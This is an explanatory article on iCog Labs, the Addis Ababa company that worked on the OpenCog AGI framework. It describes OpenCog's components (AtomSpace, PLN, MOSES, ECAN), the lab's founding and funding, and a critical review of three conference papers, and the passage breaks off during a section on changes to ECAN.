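# iCog Labs' contributions to the OpenCog artificial general intelligence framework

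## What is OpenCog, and how do the parts that iCog Labs worked on function?

iCog Labs is a software company in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia, which Getnet Aseffa and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel founded together, and which has been one of the development teams of the OpenCog project since about 2013. OpenCog is an open-source project whose purpose is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can pursue many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings, as people can. Its developers released the first code in 2008. Their approach is to run several quite different reasoning and learning programs on one shared graph of knowledge.

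*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) traces OpenCog's ideas to Webmind, an attempt in the late 1990s to run pattern-recognising agents across the internet, and then to the Novamente Cognition Engine, a proprietary system. OpenCog grew out of Novamente's decision to open parts of that engine's code. Hart and Goertzel presented the framework in *OpenCog* (2008) at the first AGI conference, held in Memphis that March. OpenCog's home page of early 2009, *The Open Cognition Project*, records that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence provided funding in January 2008 and that Google paid eleven students to write code that summer.

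Goertzel did most of the design, but the work was never based at a single organization. Early papers give addresses at Adams State College in Colorado, the Singularity Institute and Novamente. Hong Kong Polytechnic University lists a later overview by Goertzel, Ke and colleagues, *The cogprime architecture for embodied Artificial General Intelligence*, among its research.

Goertzel (2012), in *CogPrime Overview*, uses "OpenCog" for the general framework, on which people can build many kinds of systems, and "CogPrime" for one design of a roughly humanlike mind, which the OpenCog code only partly implemented. The components below belong to the original OpenCog code, now called OpenCog Classic to distinguish it from its rewrite, OpenCog Hyperon.

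### Cognitive synergy

OpenCog combines several methods because any one of them, working alone, tends to face too many possibilities. A logical reasoner with a few thousand facts can draw an enormous number of conclusions, nearly all of them useless, and a program that searches for other programs has more candidates to try with every symbol it may add. Goertzel's hypothesis of cognitive synergy is that methods working on shared knowledge can help each other with this problem, because when one gets stuck, another supplies what it lacks. The 2012 overview calls this "the main missing ingredient in AI so far".

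*Probabilistic Evolutionary Learning Overview*, by Goertzel, Looks and colleagues on the OpenCog wiki, gives two examples of how logical inference and program search could help each other. Inference could carry lessons from one program search to the next, so that the search does not start from nothing each time. Program search could help decide how much inference to do on each candidate solution.

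*Cognitive Synergy Between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, 2011) explicitly introduces cognitive synergy as a hypothesis. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2018) later gave it a mathematical form, with a definition of being "stuck" and a condition comparing the effort of solving a problem within one process with the effort of a detour through another. This makes the hypothesis more precise but doesn't settle whether it is true. That depends mainly on how much effort the detour takes. A shared memory allows two programs to help each other, but translating a problem from one program's terms into another's takes time, and the 2012 overview requires that the exchange cause no unreasonable delays.

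### The AtomSpace

The shared memory is the AtomSpace, a graph whose nodes and links are both called Atoms. Potapov, Belikov and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks*, explain it with the statement that a sparrow is a bird. It takes two nodes, one for each concept, and a link of the type that means "is a". With a truth value added for illustration, it looks like this:

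```
InheritanceLink  <strength 0.99, confidence 0.95>
    ConceptNode "sparrow"
    ConceptNode "bird"
```

The strength is the probability of the statement. The confidence is how well supported that probability is, so a guess from two sightings and an estimate from two thousand can have the same strength but different confidence.

Two properties make this more useful than a list of sentences. A link can connect other links as well as nodes, which allows statements about statements, such as "Abebe believes that a sparrow is a bird". Each Atom is also unique, so there is only one "bird" node, and components attach everything they learn about birds to it. Atoms never change, but the truth values and other numbers on them can be updated constantly and efficiently.

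A component called the pattern matcher searches the graph. A programmer writes a small graph containing variables, such as "X is a Y, and Y is a Z", and the matcher looks for every way to fill them in. If the AtomSpace also contains "a bird is an animal", one answer is sparrow, bird, animal, and the query can direct OpenCog to add a new link from "sparrow" to "animal". Determining the new link's truth value is harder, and the next component handles it.

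### Probabilistic Logic Networks

Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) is a set of inference rules, each with a formula that computes the truth value of its conclusion. It is considerably older than iCog Labs. *Probabilistic Logic Networks*, a book by Goertzel, Iklé and colleagues, is dedicated to Jeff Pressing, who was helping to develop PLN when he died in 2002.

The book shows with very small sets why a formula has to estimate. Suppose half of A lies in B, and half of B lies in C. Let A contain items 1 and 3, and B items 1 and 2. If C contains items 1 and 3, then all of A is in C. If C contains items 2 and 4, none of A is. Both cases fit the premises perfectly, so nobody can compute the right answer from the premises alone. PLN's deduction formula gives the average over the possible cases:

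sAC = sAB·sBC + (1 − sAB)(sC − sB·sBC) / (1 − sB)

Here sAB is the share of A that lies in B, sBC is the share of B that lies in C, and sAC, the value we want to know, is the share of A that lies in C. The terms sB and sC are the shares of everything under consideration that belong to B and to C.

In a made-up example, A is the animals on a certain shore, B is birds and C is animals that fly, with sAB = 0.8, sBC = 0.9, sB = 0.2 and sC = 0.3. Of every 100 animals overall, 20 are birds, and 18 of those fly. Thirty of the 100 fly, so the other 12 fliers are among the 80 non-birds, a rate of 0.15. On the shore, 80 percent of the animals are birds and fly at a rate of 0.9, which contributes 0.72. The remaining 20 percent fly at a rate of 0.15, which contributes 0.03, so the estimated share of shore animals that fly is 0.75.

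(A reader who checks this in the book will find the formula printed once, at the end of the informal derivation, with sC in a place where sB belongs. The lines just before it and the formal theorem after it both have the version above.)

The calculation assumes that A and C are independent both inside and outside B. Once we know whether something is a bird, knowing that it is on this particular shore must not change the probability that it flies. If the birds on the shore are penguins, the formula still gives 0.75, although the true value is close to zero. Goertzel and colleagues also derive the formula without assuming independence directly, by averaging over every arrangement of sets that fits the given numbers and counting each as equally likely. This explains where the independence comes from, but the formula is still wrong about the penguins. They write that known dependencies require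 a modified formula, and they accept that unknown ones will unavoidably make the results inaccurate.

A truth value has two parts, and strength is one of them. The book offers several treatments of the other. The most elaborate replaces the single number with a range from L to U and a probability b that the estimate will lie within that range after k more observations. The range narrows as evidence accumulates. For example, if b = 0.9, k = 10 and the range is 0.7 to 0.8, there is a 90 percent chance that the estimate will be between 0.7 and 0.8 after ten more observations.

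A single deduction rarely gets far, so OpenCog chains deductions together using the Unified Rule Engine, which Potapov and colleagues describe. The engine can work forward from what the AtomSpace contains, selecting premises and rules at random, or backward from a target, looking for rules that could produce it and then for rules that could produce the missing premises. At each step, the pattern matcher finds the Atoms that fit, and a short function, usually in Scheme or Python, computes the new truth value. PLN provides a measure of how much to believe a conclusion, but little guidance on which of the many available conclusions is worth drawing.

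### MOSES

PLN works on statements, whereas Meta-Optimizing Semantic Evolutionary Search (MOSES) takes a table of data and looks for a short program that reproduces it. Looks (2006) introduced MOSES in *Competent Program Evolution*, a doctoral dissertation at Washington University in St. Louis, again years before there was a team in Addis Ababa. Good evolutionary search methods need a compact set of adjustable parameters, which programs generally lack, so MOSES automatically builds such a set around a program that is already fairly good.

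A small logical problem illustrates the loop. The program takes two inputs, x and y, and should return true when exactly one of them is true.

1. Start from a reasonably good program, the "exemplar". Say it is "x or y", which is right in three of the four possible cases and wrong when both inputs are true.
2. Define the ways in which it may vary. These are its "knobs": one might switch "or" to "and", another might negate an input or attach a further condition.
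3. Search the settings of the knobs, scoring each resulting program against the data. One setting attaches "and (not x or not y)", and that version is right in all four cases.
4. Simplify the results. "Not not y" becomes "y", and "x or x" becomes "x".
5. Keep the best programs, take a new exemplar from among them, and repeat until the score is good enough or the time runs out.

The intermediate steps here are illustrative, but the result comes from an actual run. *Using MOSES to evolve programs*, a notebook by Robert Haas, runs MOSES on the same table and gets "(not x or not y) and (x or y)", with a score of 0, meaning no errors. On a table with five inputs and 32 rows, the notebook's best program scored −8.

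Evolved programs tend to accumulate code that does nothing, as *A hybrid spatial data mining approach based on fuzzy topological relations* (2017) points out. MOSES counters this by reducing candidate programs to a standard compact form. This also makes the resulting program readable to people, which is a large part of the appeal for something like medical data.

MOSES runs many such searches, each on a separate population called a "deme", which consists of an exemplar and its variations. According to *Info-Evo* (2021), all demes share one fitness function, which measures how good a program is, but each starts from its own exemplar and its own selection of inputs. MOSES also selects among the demes, dropping those that perform badly and copying those that do well, according to *Patterns of Cognition* (2021).

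### Economic Attention Networks

The rule engine and MOSES cannot examine everything in a large AtomSpace, so Economic Attention Networks (ECAN) allocates processing time and determines what stays in memory. *Economic Attention Networks*, which Ikle’, Pitt and colleagues presented at the 2009 AGI conference, describes ECAN, which was already running in OpenCog at the time.

Every Atom holds two artificial currencies. Short-term importance (STI) represents how urgent the Atom is now, and long-term importance (LTI) represents how much it is worth keeping in memory. When an Atom is useful to another component, such as PLN, a central bank pays it a wage. Atoms also pay rent, so at each update an Atom's new STI is its old STI minus rent plus wages.

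An Atom pays no rent if its STI is at most a twentieth of the recent maximum. Above that level, rent rises with the logarithm of STI. If the recent maximum is 100, an Atom at 5 pays nothing, and an Atom at 100 pays a little over twice as much as one at 20. The total amount of currency stays the same unless the system explicitly adds or removes some. This is the main difference from spreading activation in many neural networks, where nothing stops the total activation from growing.

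The Atoms with the highest STI make up the attentional focus. Hebbian links, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that things active together become connected, record the probability that if one Atom is in the focus, another is too. Atoms pass part of their STI along these links. If a conversation about sparrows raises the STI of the "sparrow" Atom, the STI of "bird" and "nest" may also rise before any component accesses them. A forgetting process removes the Atoms with the lowest LTI.

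Ikle’ and colleagues tested ECAN as a memory by imprinting patterns on the network and then trying to recover them from noisy versions. They proved that the system settles into a stable state for suitable parameter settings, and reported that denser networks could store more patterns. They called the performance acceptable and left detailed results to a later paper. This work supports ECAN as an associative memory but doesn't show that it steers a reasoner toward the right facts.

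### Language, drives and patterns

One way to add knowledge to the AtomSpace is to convert it from English text. The text first goes through Link Grammar, a parser from Carnegie Mellon University that OpenCog hosts alongside its own code. Link Grammar draws labelled links between pairs of words. In "The cat chased a mouse", it links "cat" to "chased" as its subject and "mouse" to "chased" as its object. RelEx then turns these links into relations that depend less on the wording, roughly subject(chase, cat) and object(chase, mouse), and notes that the verb is in the past tense. Finally, a set of rules called RelEx2Logic, or R2L, converts the relations into Atoms, with a predicate node for "chase" and a link that applies it to the cat and the mouse, in that order. PLN can then reason from the sentence as it would from any other statement, though any error in the parse carries over into the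 Atoms it uses.

OpenPsi follows the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory. It gives an agent drives, such as a need for energy or company, and tracks how well each is satisfied. It chooses among rules of the form "in this situation, this action serves this goal", and the agent's emotional state affects the choice.

The pattern miner searches the AtomSpace for recurring structures, such as many Atoms linked to both "bird" and "nests in trees". It can also rank these structures by surprise, placing highest the combinations that occur much more often than the frequency of their parts would predict.

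## How did a team in Addis Ababa come to work on OpenCog?

OpenCog's link to Ethiopia began with a series of public lectures. In 2011 Getnet Aseffa, a young Ethiopian roboticist, became enthusiastic about the Singularity, a predicted moment when machines overtake human intelligence and technology starts to advance faster than people can follow. He wrote to Amara Angelica of KurzweilAI.net, a website connected with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Angelica sent him material for seminars in Addis Ababa on AGI, nanotechnology and self-driving cars. Around 700 people attended each seminar, according to Goertzel's *Four Days at the Frontiers of Ethiopian Futurism* (2012).

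Angelica also knew Goertzel and introduced the two men by email. Getnet invited Goertzel to help plan Ethiopia's first AI research lab. Goertzel was splitting his time that year between Washington and Hong Kong, and in September 2012 he stopped in Addis Ababa for four days on one of his trips between them.

Computer science teaching seemed reasonably strong to Goertzel on the visit, but jobs were scarce and a programmer earned perhaps $100 to $200 a month. The Addis Ababa Institute of Technology (AAIT), part of Addis Ababa University, listed AI courses in its catalogue but had no staff with the expertise to teach them. Fast internet was available but expensive, and shipping a $5 electronic part from abroad could cost $100. Goertzel and the institute's administrators discussed opening an AI lab on its campus, but Getnet and Goertzel founded a private company instead.

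Goertzel told the story more fully two years later, in a short history of the lab that he wrote on a flight to Addis Ababa. A publicist for the foundation of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender, had asked for material for an article about the lab. The history (Goertzel 2014) appears in *Hello from Jeffrey Epstein's Foundation*, an email of August 15, 2014, which the US Justice Department released among the Epstein files (first page EFTA00693914). Goertzel wrote it for publicity, so its optimism needs some discounting, but it is the most detailed first-hand account of how the lab worked.

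### Seed money, name and founding date

According to the email, the plan for an AI outsourcing firm came out of Goertzel's conversations with Getnet. Goertzel was confident of finding customers, because software development cost much less in Ethiopia than in India, China or Eastern Europe. But he didn't know who would pay for the months the programmers would spend learning AI and earning nothing. An ordinary outsourcing firm could have skipped this training, but Getnet wanted to work on AI.

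The money came from Sander Olson, a technology investor from Maryland who also wrote for the futurist blog Next Big Future. Goertzel described Getnet's group to Olson on a visit to Washington, and Olson offered seed funding to train a first team. Goertzel doesn't give the amount. The email spells the surname both "Olson" and "Olsen", and iCog Labs lists a "Sander Olsen" as strategic advisor on an older leadership page.

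The company was first called Addis AI Lab. Tseagye's *Artificial Intelligence In Addis*, published in a local magazine in November 2013, used that name, and iCog's editors later added a note explaining the change. (The company's website spells the writer's surname Tseagye, Tsegaye and Tsegay on different pages.) The new name was in use by July 2014, when Goertzel pointed it out to the publicist.

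Sources disagree about the founding year. iCog Labs gives 2013 in *About iCog*, a profile from about 2018, and on its current home page. *Artificial Intelligence Ignites in Ethiopia*, an unsigned draft article from the Epstein files, gives 2012. The earlier date may reflect Goertzel's visit and the first planning, which took place in 2012. Tsegay, in *AIs, Ethiopian Food and iCog Labs*, dates the company's seminars with AAIT from that year but its research and software projects from 2013. The better date for a working company with programmers is 2013.

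### How the team learned and earned its living

None of the programmers Getnet introduced to Goertzel knew much about AI. They had little experience with agile development, in which a team builds software in short cycles and revises it often, or with GitHub, the website where OpenCog's developers share and review code. The founders therefore paired each programmer in Addis Ababa with an OpenCog developer elsewhere, usually in Hong Kong, where Goertzel had a team at Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The new staff also relied heavily on Coursera's online courses. Later hires had an easier time because the first group could train them.

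In early 2014 two of the early iCog programmers moved to the Hong Kong team because Goertzel wanted to bring the two groups closer together. One of them may have been Amen Belayneh, a programmer whom Tsegay lists among the Hong Kong visitors to Addis Ababa in February 2015. The move makes it harder to say which team did what, because iCog had recruited and trained the two programmers, but what they wrote in Hong Kong was the work of another team with its own funding.

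The training also included visits to Addis Ababa. In January 2014 Goertzel came with Cosmo Harrigan from Seattle and two colleagues from Hong Kong, one of whom, Ruiting Lian, worked on language processing. They spent the first two days in the office working with the local staff, and explained how to write programs for processing natural language. Tsegaye's account of the week is better evidence of close contact than of what anyone built, because Tsegaye was not a programmer.

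The same visit included a meeting at AAIT about a master's degree in AI. Goertzel had already helped draft a curriculum on iCog's behalf. The institute promised to launch the programme, Goertzel and colleagues would lecture online, and iCog would build the lecture platform. Tseagye had expected the programme to open by the end of fall 2014.

There is little sign that it did. In a long report on the February 2015 visit, Tsegay doesn't mention the degree, and describes a badly organised seminar at AAIT where the room changed at the last minute and each speaker had seven minutes. The company went on teaching people itself, and on the last morning of the visit Goertzel lectured to iCog's interns on OpenCog.

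The plan was to fund the OpenCog research through AI projects for outside clients. In November 2013 the lab had five research projects outsourced by OpenCog and one small commercial project. By August 2014, Goertzel was describing iCog as self-supporting through consulting, with customers in Hong Kong, the United States, Taiwan and Australia. Client work sometimes overlapped with work on OpenCog, as in the robotics and genomics projects, but not always. The 2018 profile also lists sales forecasting for the chocolate maker Hershey's and a customer-service chatbot for BuildDirect, a Canadian seller of building materials.

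iCog was "self-supporting" only in a qualified sense. The projects in its profile include work for Hanson Robotics, where Goertzel was chief scientist, and for SingularityNET, which he founded in 2017. iCog earned money from these contracts, but part of its business depended on its co-founder's other ventures. This gave it a steadier source of AI work than a new firm in Addis Ababa would normally have had, but also made it dependent on how well those ventures did.

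### The person-years argument

Goertzel's larger reason for wanting programmers in Ethiopia was the cost of building OpenCog. He believed its design could lead to human-level AI, but he wrote in the 2014 email that building the system might still take hundreds more person-years of work. Generations of graduate students could do that work slowly, or a large technology company could do it through a coordinated effort. A third possibility was low-cost development somewhere like Ethiopia, which private donors or a consulting business could afford.

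At the wages of $100 to $200 a month that Goertzel reported in 2012, salaries for 300 person-years of work would total between $360,000 and $720,000. Experienced AI programmers would presumably earn more, and the estimate leaves out equipment, management and training. Even several times that amount would be small for such an ambitious project.

The small number of developers is a much bigger problem. The OpenCog Foundation, the project's nonprofit, described an Addis Ababa lab with "a staff of 10 developers" on its page for Google's 2015 Summer of Code, a programme that pays students to write open-source software. Ten developers who did no client work would need 30 years to complete 300 person-years.

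But the money came from clients. If, for illustration, a client's payment for one programmer covered the salaries of three, a third of the staff's time would go to commercial work. That would leave between six and seven person-years a year for OpenCog, and the 300 person-years would take 45 years. Lower wages improve this ratio because each contract supports more researchers, but ten people can still do no more than ten person-years of work a year.

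Goertzel expected others to share the work with the Addis team. In *Publicity, funding, book published, AGI, etc*, an email to Epstein (Goertzel, 2013), he expected to have ten programmers working on OpenCog in Hong Kong the following year. Twenty people working full-time would need 15 years, but volunteers and developers elsewhere would shorten that. This makes the argument more reasonable as a case for Ethiopia's contribution, but the teams were still very small for the speed Goertzel hoped for. In the November 2013 magazine article, he expected the world to solve AI within the decade.

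Goertzel wrote that Ethiopia had a surplus of able graduates and that the team could have grown much faster, but he wanted each new programmer to get a solid grounding first. So the project was short of people who already understood OpenCog and had time to teach it. Pairing every beginner with one of them used up some of the expert time that the project was trying to save.

In *Brainfood*, another email to Epstein, Goertzel (2016) proposed a three-year OpenCog programme costing $6 million, or perhaps $4 million with "copious use of inexpensive overseas folks". He didn't say in the email where these people would be. A saving of a third is substantial, but far less than the difference in wages alone would suggest, probably because the plan still needed expensive senior developers.

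The estimate of hundreds of person-years is very uncertain. Goertzel compared it with Linux, the open-source operating system, which by the figure he cited had taken more than 70,000 person-years, over 200 times the 300 assumed here. If human-level AI needed a tenth of the effort that went into Linux, a team of ten would need 700 years. If the design doesn't work, these calculations are irrelevant, however low the wages are.

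iCog Labs later grew, but its published figures can't be used in the same calculation. The profile from about 2018 lists 21 full-time programmers and engineers and more than 30 part-time junior programmers. The company's current home page lists "200+" experts and offices in Dubai and Addis Ababa. Both figures cover the whole company, including people who build products for clients, and don't list separately those working on OpenCog or its successor, Hyperon.

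### Did Jeffrey Epstein fund the lab?

Publicity for Jeffrey Epstein credited his foundation with a leading role in this history. *Jeffrey Epstein AI*, draft text for a website, is headlined "Jeffrey Epstein Helps Launch AI in Ethiopia" and names Addis AI Lab as the recipient of money from the foundation and the Hong Kong government.

Goertzel corrected this in the August 2014 email, which also went to Epstein. He wrote that the foundation had not funded iCog Labs or the OpenCog researchers there. He said its money had all gone to the Hong Kong team, while iCog had started with Olson's investment and then supported itself through consulting. This is fairly strong evidence, since Goertzel was hoping for more money from Epstein and had no obvious reason to understate what Epstein had already given. *A Harvard Financier, Jeffrey Epstein, Advances Artificial Intelligence in Ethiopia*, a draft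 article that uses material from the email, names Olson as the seed investor but still credits Epstein's support for Hong Kong with making the lab sustainable.

The Hong Kong government paid 90 percent of certain research grants only if someone else paid the remaining 10 percent, so OpenCog developers in Hong Kong needed private donors. In *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong*, a 2026 investigation for the South China Morning Post, Mycroft found that Epstein had committed at least US$113,000 to help secure these grants. The Addis Ababa team benefited indirectly because the Hong Kong developers were training its programmers.

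However, the email covers only the time before August 15, 2014. In it, Goertzel told the publicist that support for iCog's OpenCog research "would be awesome". Epstein apparently gave some support soon afterwards. *Goertzel vs Epstein*, Goertzel's statement from early 2026, lists a donation of $25,000 "to the AI Lab in Ethiopia" under 2014. According to Goertzel, Epstein was interested largely because he wanted to issue a press release about funding AI in Africa.

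Goertzel reconstructed the list mostly from the released emails and warns that details may be slightly off. If both accounts are correct, the donation came in the last months of 2014, more than a year after the lab started work, so Epstein didn't help to launch it but probably did help to fund it later. The statement lists no other gift to the lab, although it includes $30,000 in 2015 for an unnamed team's longevity research. Goertzel puts Epstein's total support for his projects at about $360,000 over roughly seventeen years. The $25,000 was a small part of that, but at 2012 wages it would have paid ten programmers in Addis Ababa for at least a year.

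## What did the papers with Ethiopian co-authors find?

Between 2014 and 2016, the annual AGI conferences published three papers on cognitive synergy written partly by the Addis Ababa and Hong Kong teams. Two test whether ECAN can direct PLN to the relevant facts, a question the early work on ECAN had left unanswered. The third uses PLN to generalise patterns that MOSES found in genetic data.

The connection with iCog Labs is looser than the authors' names might suggest. Only Amen Belayneh, in 2014, and Selamawit Yilma and Meseret Dastaw, in 2015, gave the lab as an address. Belayneh also gave Hong Kong Polytechnic University in 2014, and only the university in 2015, which fits the transfer of two iCog programmers to Hong Kong in early 2014. Misgana Bayetta, another author at the university in 2015, is almost certainly the Misgana Bayetta Belachew of the 2016 paper. Bayetta may have been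 the second programmer who moved, but the papers don't confirm this. No author of the 2016 paper gave iCog Labs as an address, and none of the three papers describes each author's contribution.

### Attention on two standard problems (2014)

In *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*, Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues (2014) tried PLN and ECAN on two problems commonly used with Markov logic networks, another method for reasoning with uncertain rules. In these networks, each rule has a weight, and a situation that breaks the rule becomes less probable instead of impossible.

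The first problem, called "smokes", is about a few imaginary people. The program knows some facts about who smokes and who is friends with whom. It also has rules that smoking tends to cause cancer and that friends tend to have the same smoking habits, and it has to estimate each person's probability of cancer. PLN worked backward from that question. Harrigan and colleagues compared its answers with published ones from a Markov logic network:

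| Person | PLN | Markov logic network |
|---|---|---|
| Edward | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Anna | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Bob | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Frank | 0.45 | 0.45 |

They considered the two sets of answers reasonably similar. Both methods put Edward first and Anna second, although their estimates for Anna differ by 0.15. The people are invented, so there is no correct answer to compare the estimates with, and the test mainly shows that PLN gives sensible results on a small example. PLN gave all four estimates a confidence of 1, the maximum, which seems too high for conclusions that depend on loose rules about friends.

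The second problem is much larger. The program has to sort research papers into subject categories using their authors and citations, with 15 rules and about 430,000 pieces of evidence, or 1,000 in a reduced version. Human raters agree on a paper's category 72 percent of the time. Simple statistical methods reach up to 66 percent, and Markov logic networks do about as well. Harrigan and colleagues published the rules and evidence they gave to PLN, but didn't report how many papers it put in the right category. They concluded that PLN could handle both problems adequately, but readers can check the results only for the first.

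Adding ECAN made little difference. The authors described this part of the work as "more educational than successful" and gave no measurements. The likely reason, at least for the smokes problem, is that almost every fact is relevant to the answer, so ECAN had little to filter out.

Harrigan and colleagues therefore predicted that ECAN would help if the smokes problem included many irrelevant facts about the people in it, because ECAN should be able to keep PLN's attention on the relevant ones. For the other problem, they suggested adding the words that appear in each research paper. Most of these words would not be good clues to a paper's subject, but once PLN found a useful one, such as "neuron", ECAN could pass importance to "synapse", and PLN wouldn't have to try every word in the collection. They tested the prediction about the smokes problem two years later.

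### Genes and long life (2015)

*Speculative Scientific Inference via Synergetic Combination of Probabilistic Logic and Evolutionary Pattern* (Goertzel, Geisweiller and colleagues, 2015) paired PLN with MOSES instead. It worked on gene expression, or how active each gene is in a person's cells. Two of its ten authors, Yilma and Dastaw, were at iCog Labs. The others included Bayetta and Belayneh in Hong Kong, and Eddie Monroe and Mike Duncan at SciCog Systems, a California company.

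They reasoned that MOSES can search a large table for patterns but has trouble finding abstract ones, because it would have to try too many programs. PLN can work with abstractions, but it can't efficiently scan a large dataset for weak patterns. So MOSES would find concrete patterns, and PLN would generalise them using what biologists already know about the genes.

By Goertzel and colleagues' description, the data came from 50 people in their nineties and 50 middle-aged controls. MOSES looked for a program that could tell the two groups apart. The authors chose one of the simpler results as their example. It classifies a person as a nonagenarian if at least one of these four conditions holds:

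1. TTC3 or ZNF542P is low; LOC285484 is low, RAI2 is low or CCNA1 is high; and SERPING1 is high or NLRC3 is low.
2. SEMA7A, LOC285484 and LOC100996246 are all low.
3. SEMA7A and TJP2 are high, and ARMC10 is low.
4. LOC100996246, PSRC1 and SLC7A5P1 are all high.

The names refer to genes. "High" means above the median, and "low" here means not above it. The paper is inconsistent about which median it uses. The text compares a gene's activity with that of other genes in the same person, while the formal definition in OpenCog's notation compares it with the same gene's activity in other people. The second makes more sense, since some genes are normally much more active than others.

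This program is readable but hard to interpret. A low level of SEMA7A counts toward being a nonagenarian in the second condition, and a high level does so in the third. The gene's effect therefore depends on the other genes, so the program doesn't identify it as a gene for or against long life.

#### How good was the program?

The authors reported that the program found 92% of the nonagenarians (a recall of 0.92). Of the people it classified as nonagenarians, 60% really were (a precision of 0.6), and it classified 77% of all the people correctly (an accuracy of 0.77).

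These three figures can't all be right for 50 nonagenarians and 50 controls. A recall of 0.92 means the program found 46 of the 50 nonagenarians. For its precision to be 0.6, it must also have misclassified about 31 controls. That leaves 19 controls classified correctly, so the accuracy would be 65 out of 100, or 0.65. The figures fit if there were 100 controls, because 69 would then be classified correctly and the accuracy would be 115 out of 150, or 0.77.

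If there were 100 controls, a program that classified everyone as a control would be right 67 percent of the time. An accuracy of 77 percent is better, but not by much, and the authors called the statistics moderate. They didn't mention setting aside some people's data for testing. With so many genes and so few people, a search can easily find combinations that separate the groups by chance, so the program might do worse on new people.

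#### From one program to a general hypothesis

PLN then took the third condition and generalised it in several steps:

1. It separated the condition from the rest of the program, which gave the statement that high SEMA7A, high TJP2 and low ARMC10 together imply that a person is a nonagenarian.
2. The AtomSpace contained the statement that a human nonagenarian is long-lived. PLN concluded that the same combination of genes implies long life.
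3. It looked up the genes in the Gene Ontology, a public catalogue that groups genes by what they do. TJP2 belongs to a group involved in apoptosis, the process by which cells destroy themselves. ARMC10 belongs to the group "regulation of growth". SEMA7A belongs to a narrower group concerned with the growth of nerve fibres, which is part of "regulation of growth" three levels up.
4. The AtomSpace also had a link between the apoptosis group and long life, because biologists had already associated several genes in that group with longevity. This made it more plausible that TJP2 matters, and PLN raised its estimate that the other two genes matter as well.
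5. Since SEMA7A and ARMC10 both regulate growth, PLN replaced them with their shared group. The result was the hypothesis that TJP2 in combination with growth-regulating genes tends to promote long life.

Goertzel and colleagues found the last step interesting because a human scientist looking at the same data might form this kind of abstraction. The step shows fairly clearly how MOSES and PLN could complement each other, since MOSES had no information about what the genes do and PLN had not searched the measurements.

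The authors left the truth values out of the example. They wrote only that the final statement would have a probability below 0.1 for any sensible settings, but well above that of a similar statement about a random gene and a random group, for which they gave no figure. They described such results as speculative hypotheses to guide further experiments, which is a reasonable use for an improbable statement if it really is more probable than the alternatives.

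The steps themselves also have problems. In ordinary logic, if "A or B" implies C, then A alone implies C, but this doesn't carry over to probabilities. The program's precision of 0.6 is an average over everyone it classified as a nonagenarian, and people who met only the third condition might have been nonagenarians much less often. PLN would need separate evidence for that condition to give it a good truth value.

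The generalisation also omits whether each gene should be high or low. The original condition requires ARMC10 to be low, but one of the statements in step 4 links high ARMC10 to long life. The final hypothesis refers only to growth-regulating genes, so a biologist who wanted to test it wouldn't know which way to change them.

Comparing people in their nineties with people in middle age creates a more basic problem. Gene activity changes with age, so a difference between the groups may be an effect of old age rather than a reason people reached it. Some of the middle-aged controls will presumably reach their nineties too. Measuring people at the same age and then waiting to see who lived longest would give better evidence, but it would take decades.

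Goertzel and colleagues wrote that MOSES and PLN together could generalise from large datasets "significantly better than either algorithm can alone". They called this an empirical finding, but the paper has no experiment comparing the combination with either algorithm alone. It gives a worked example, using a program and a few gene groups that they chose from many.

The researchers acknowledged that the main obstacle was PLN's lack of an effective way to decide which rules to apply and in what order. ECAN could help choose the genes, but not the rules. This suggests that PLN could carry out the example's chain of inferences but would not readily have found it without help. The researchers proposed running many inferences and recording which sequences of rules tended to be useful, so that PLN could prefer those sequences later. They also proposed sending the most promising genes back to MOSES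 as a shorter list of inputs, which would turn the one-way process into a loop.

### The noisy smokes experiment (2016)

*Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation* (Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues, 2016) returned to the 2014 prediction. Belachew's listed affiliations were the OpenCog Foundation, Hanson Robotics and Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Three reviewers read each of the 67 submissions to that year's conference, according to its proceedings, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Steunebrink, Wang and Goertzel, 2016). Goertzel chaired the conference and co-edited the proceedings.

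The authors added irrelevant people to the smokes problem. They created M random smokers and gave each five associates. The statements that these people smoked had a strength of 0.2, and those about their friendships had a strength of 0.85. The original people and facts stayed in the AtomSpace, and PLN still had to infer the same conclusions about Anna, Bob, Edward and Frank.

This time PLN worked forward from the available facts. It chose each starting Atom by tournament selection, drawing several candidates at random and taking the one with the highest STI. An Atom with high STI was therefore more likely to take part in an inference, but others still had a chance.

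#### Measuring surprise

When PLN reached a surprising conclusion, the system raised that conclusion's STI. It measured surprise by comparing the conclusion's truth value with that of a more general statement. For example, "Bob smokes" is surprising if Bob is much more likely to smoke than the average person in the AtomSpace, and "Bob and Jim are friends" is surprising if they are much more likely to be friends than two random people.

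They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The surprise score was

surprise = JSD × 10^JSD

A divergence of 0.1 gives a score of about 0.13, and one of 0.5 gives about 1.58, so a fivefold increase in divergence raises the score more than twelvefold. The authors wanted to exaggerate such differences so that the most surprising conclusions would stand out. They had no theoretical reason for this formula and wrote that finding a better-motivated one was still a research problem.

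To see what such a divergence might represent, suppose that the average person smokes with probability 0.2 and PLN concludes that Bob smokes with probability 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, the JSD is about 0.40 and the score is about 1. If PLN concludes that Bob smokes with probability 0.3, the score is only about 0.01. (This calculation uses the strengths alone and ignores confidence.)

ECAN then spread some of the extra STI to related Atoms, such as those for Bob's friends. Any surprising results PLN drew from these Atoms raised the STI in the same area again.

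#### Changes to ECAN

The researchers had to change ECAN in two ways during the experiments. One change was to the attentional focus, which had consisted of all Atoms with STI above a fixed threshold. With many random people in the AtomSpace, the focus sometimes grew so large that PLN slowed down and spent much of its time on noise. The researchers limited it to the 30 Atoms with the highest STI, and defended this crude limit by pointing out that human working memory is also small.

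The other change was to the rent that Atoms pay. ECAN had let rent and wages stay out of balance until the central bank's reserves were very far from their starting value, which made the system behave erratically. The authors adjusted the rent in every cycle so that total rent roughly matched total wages.

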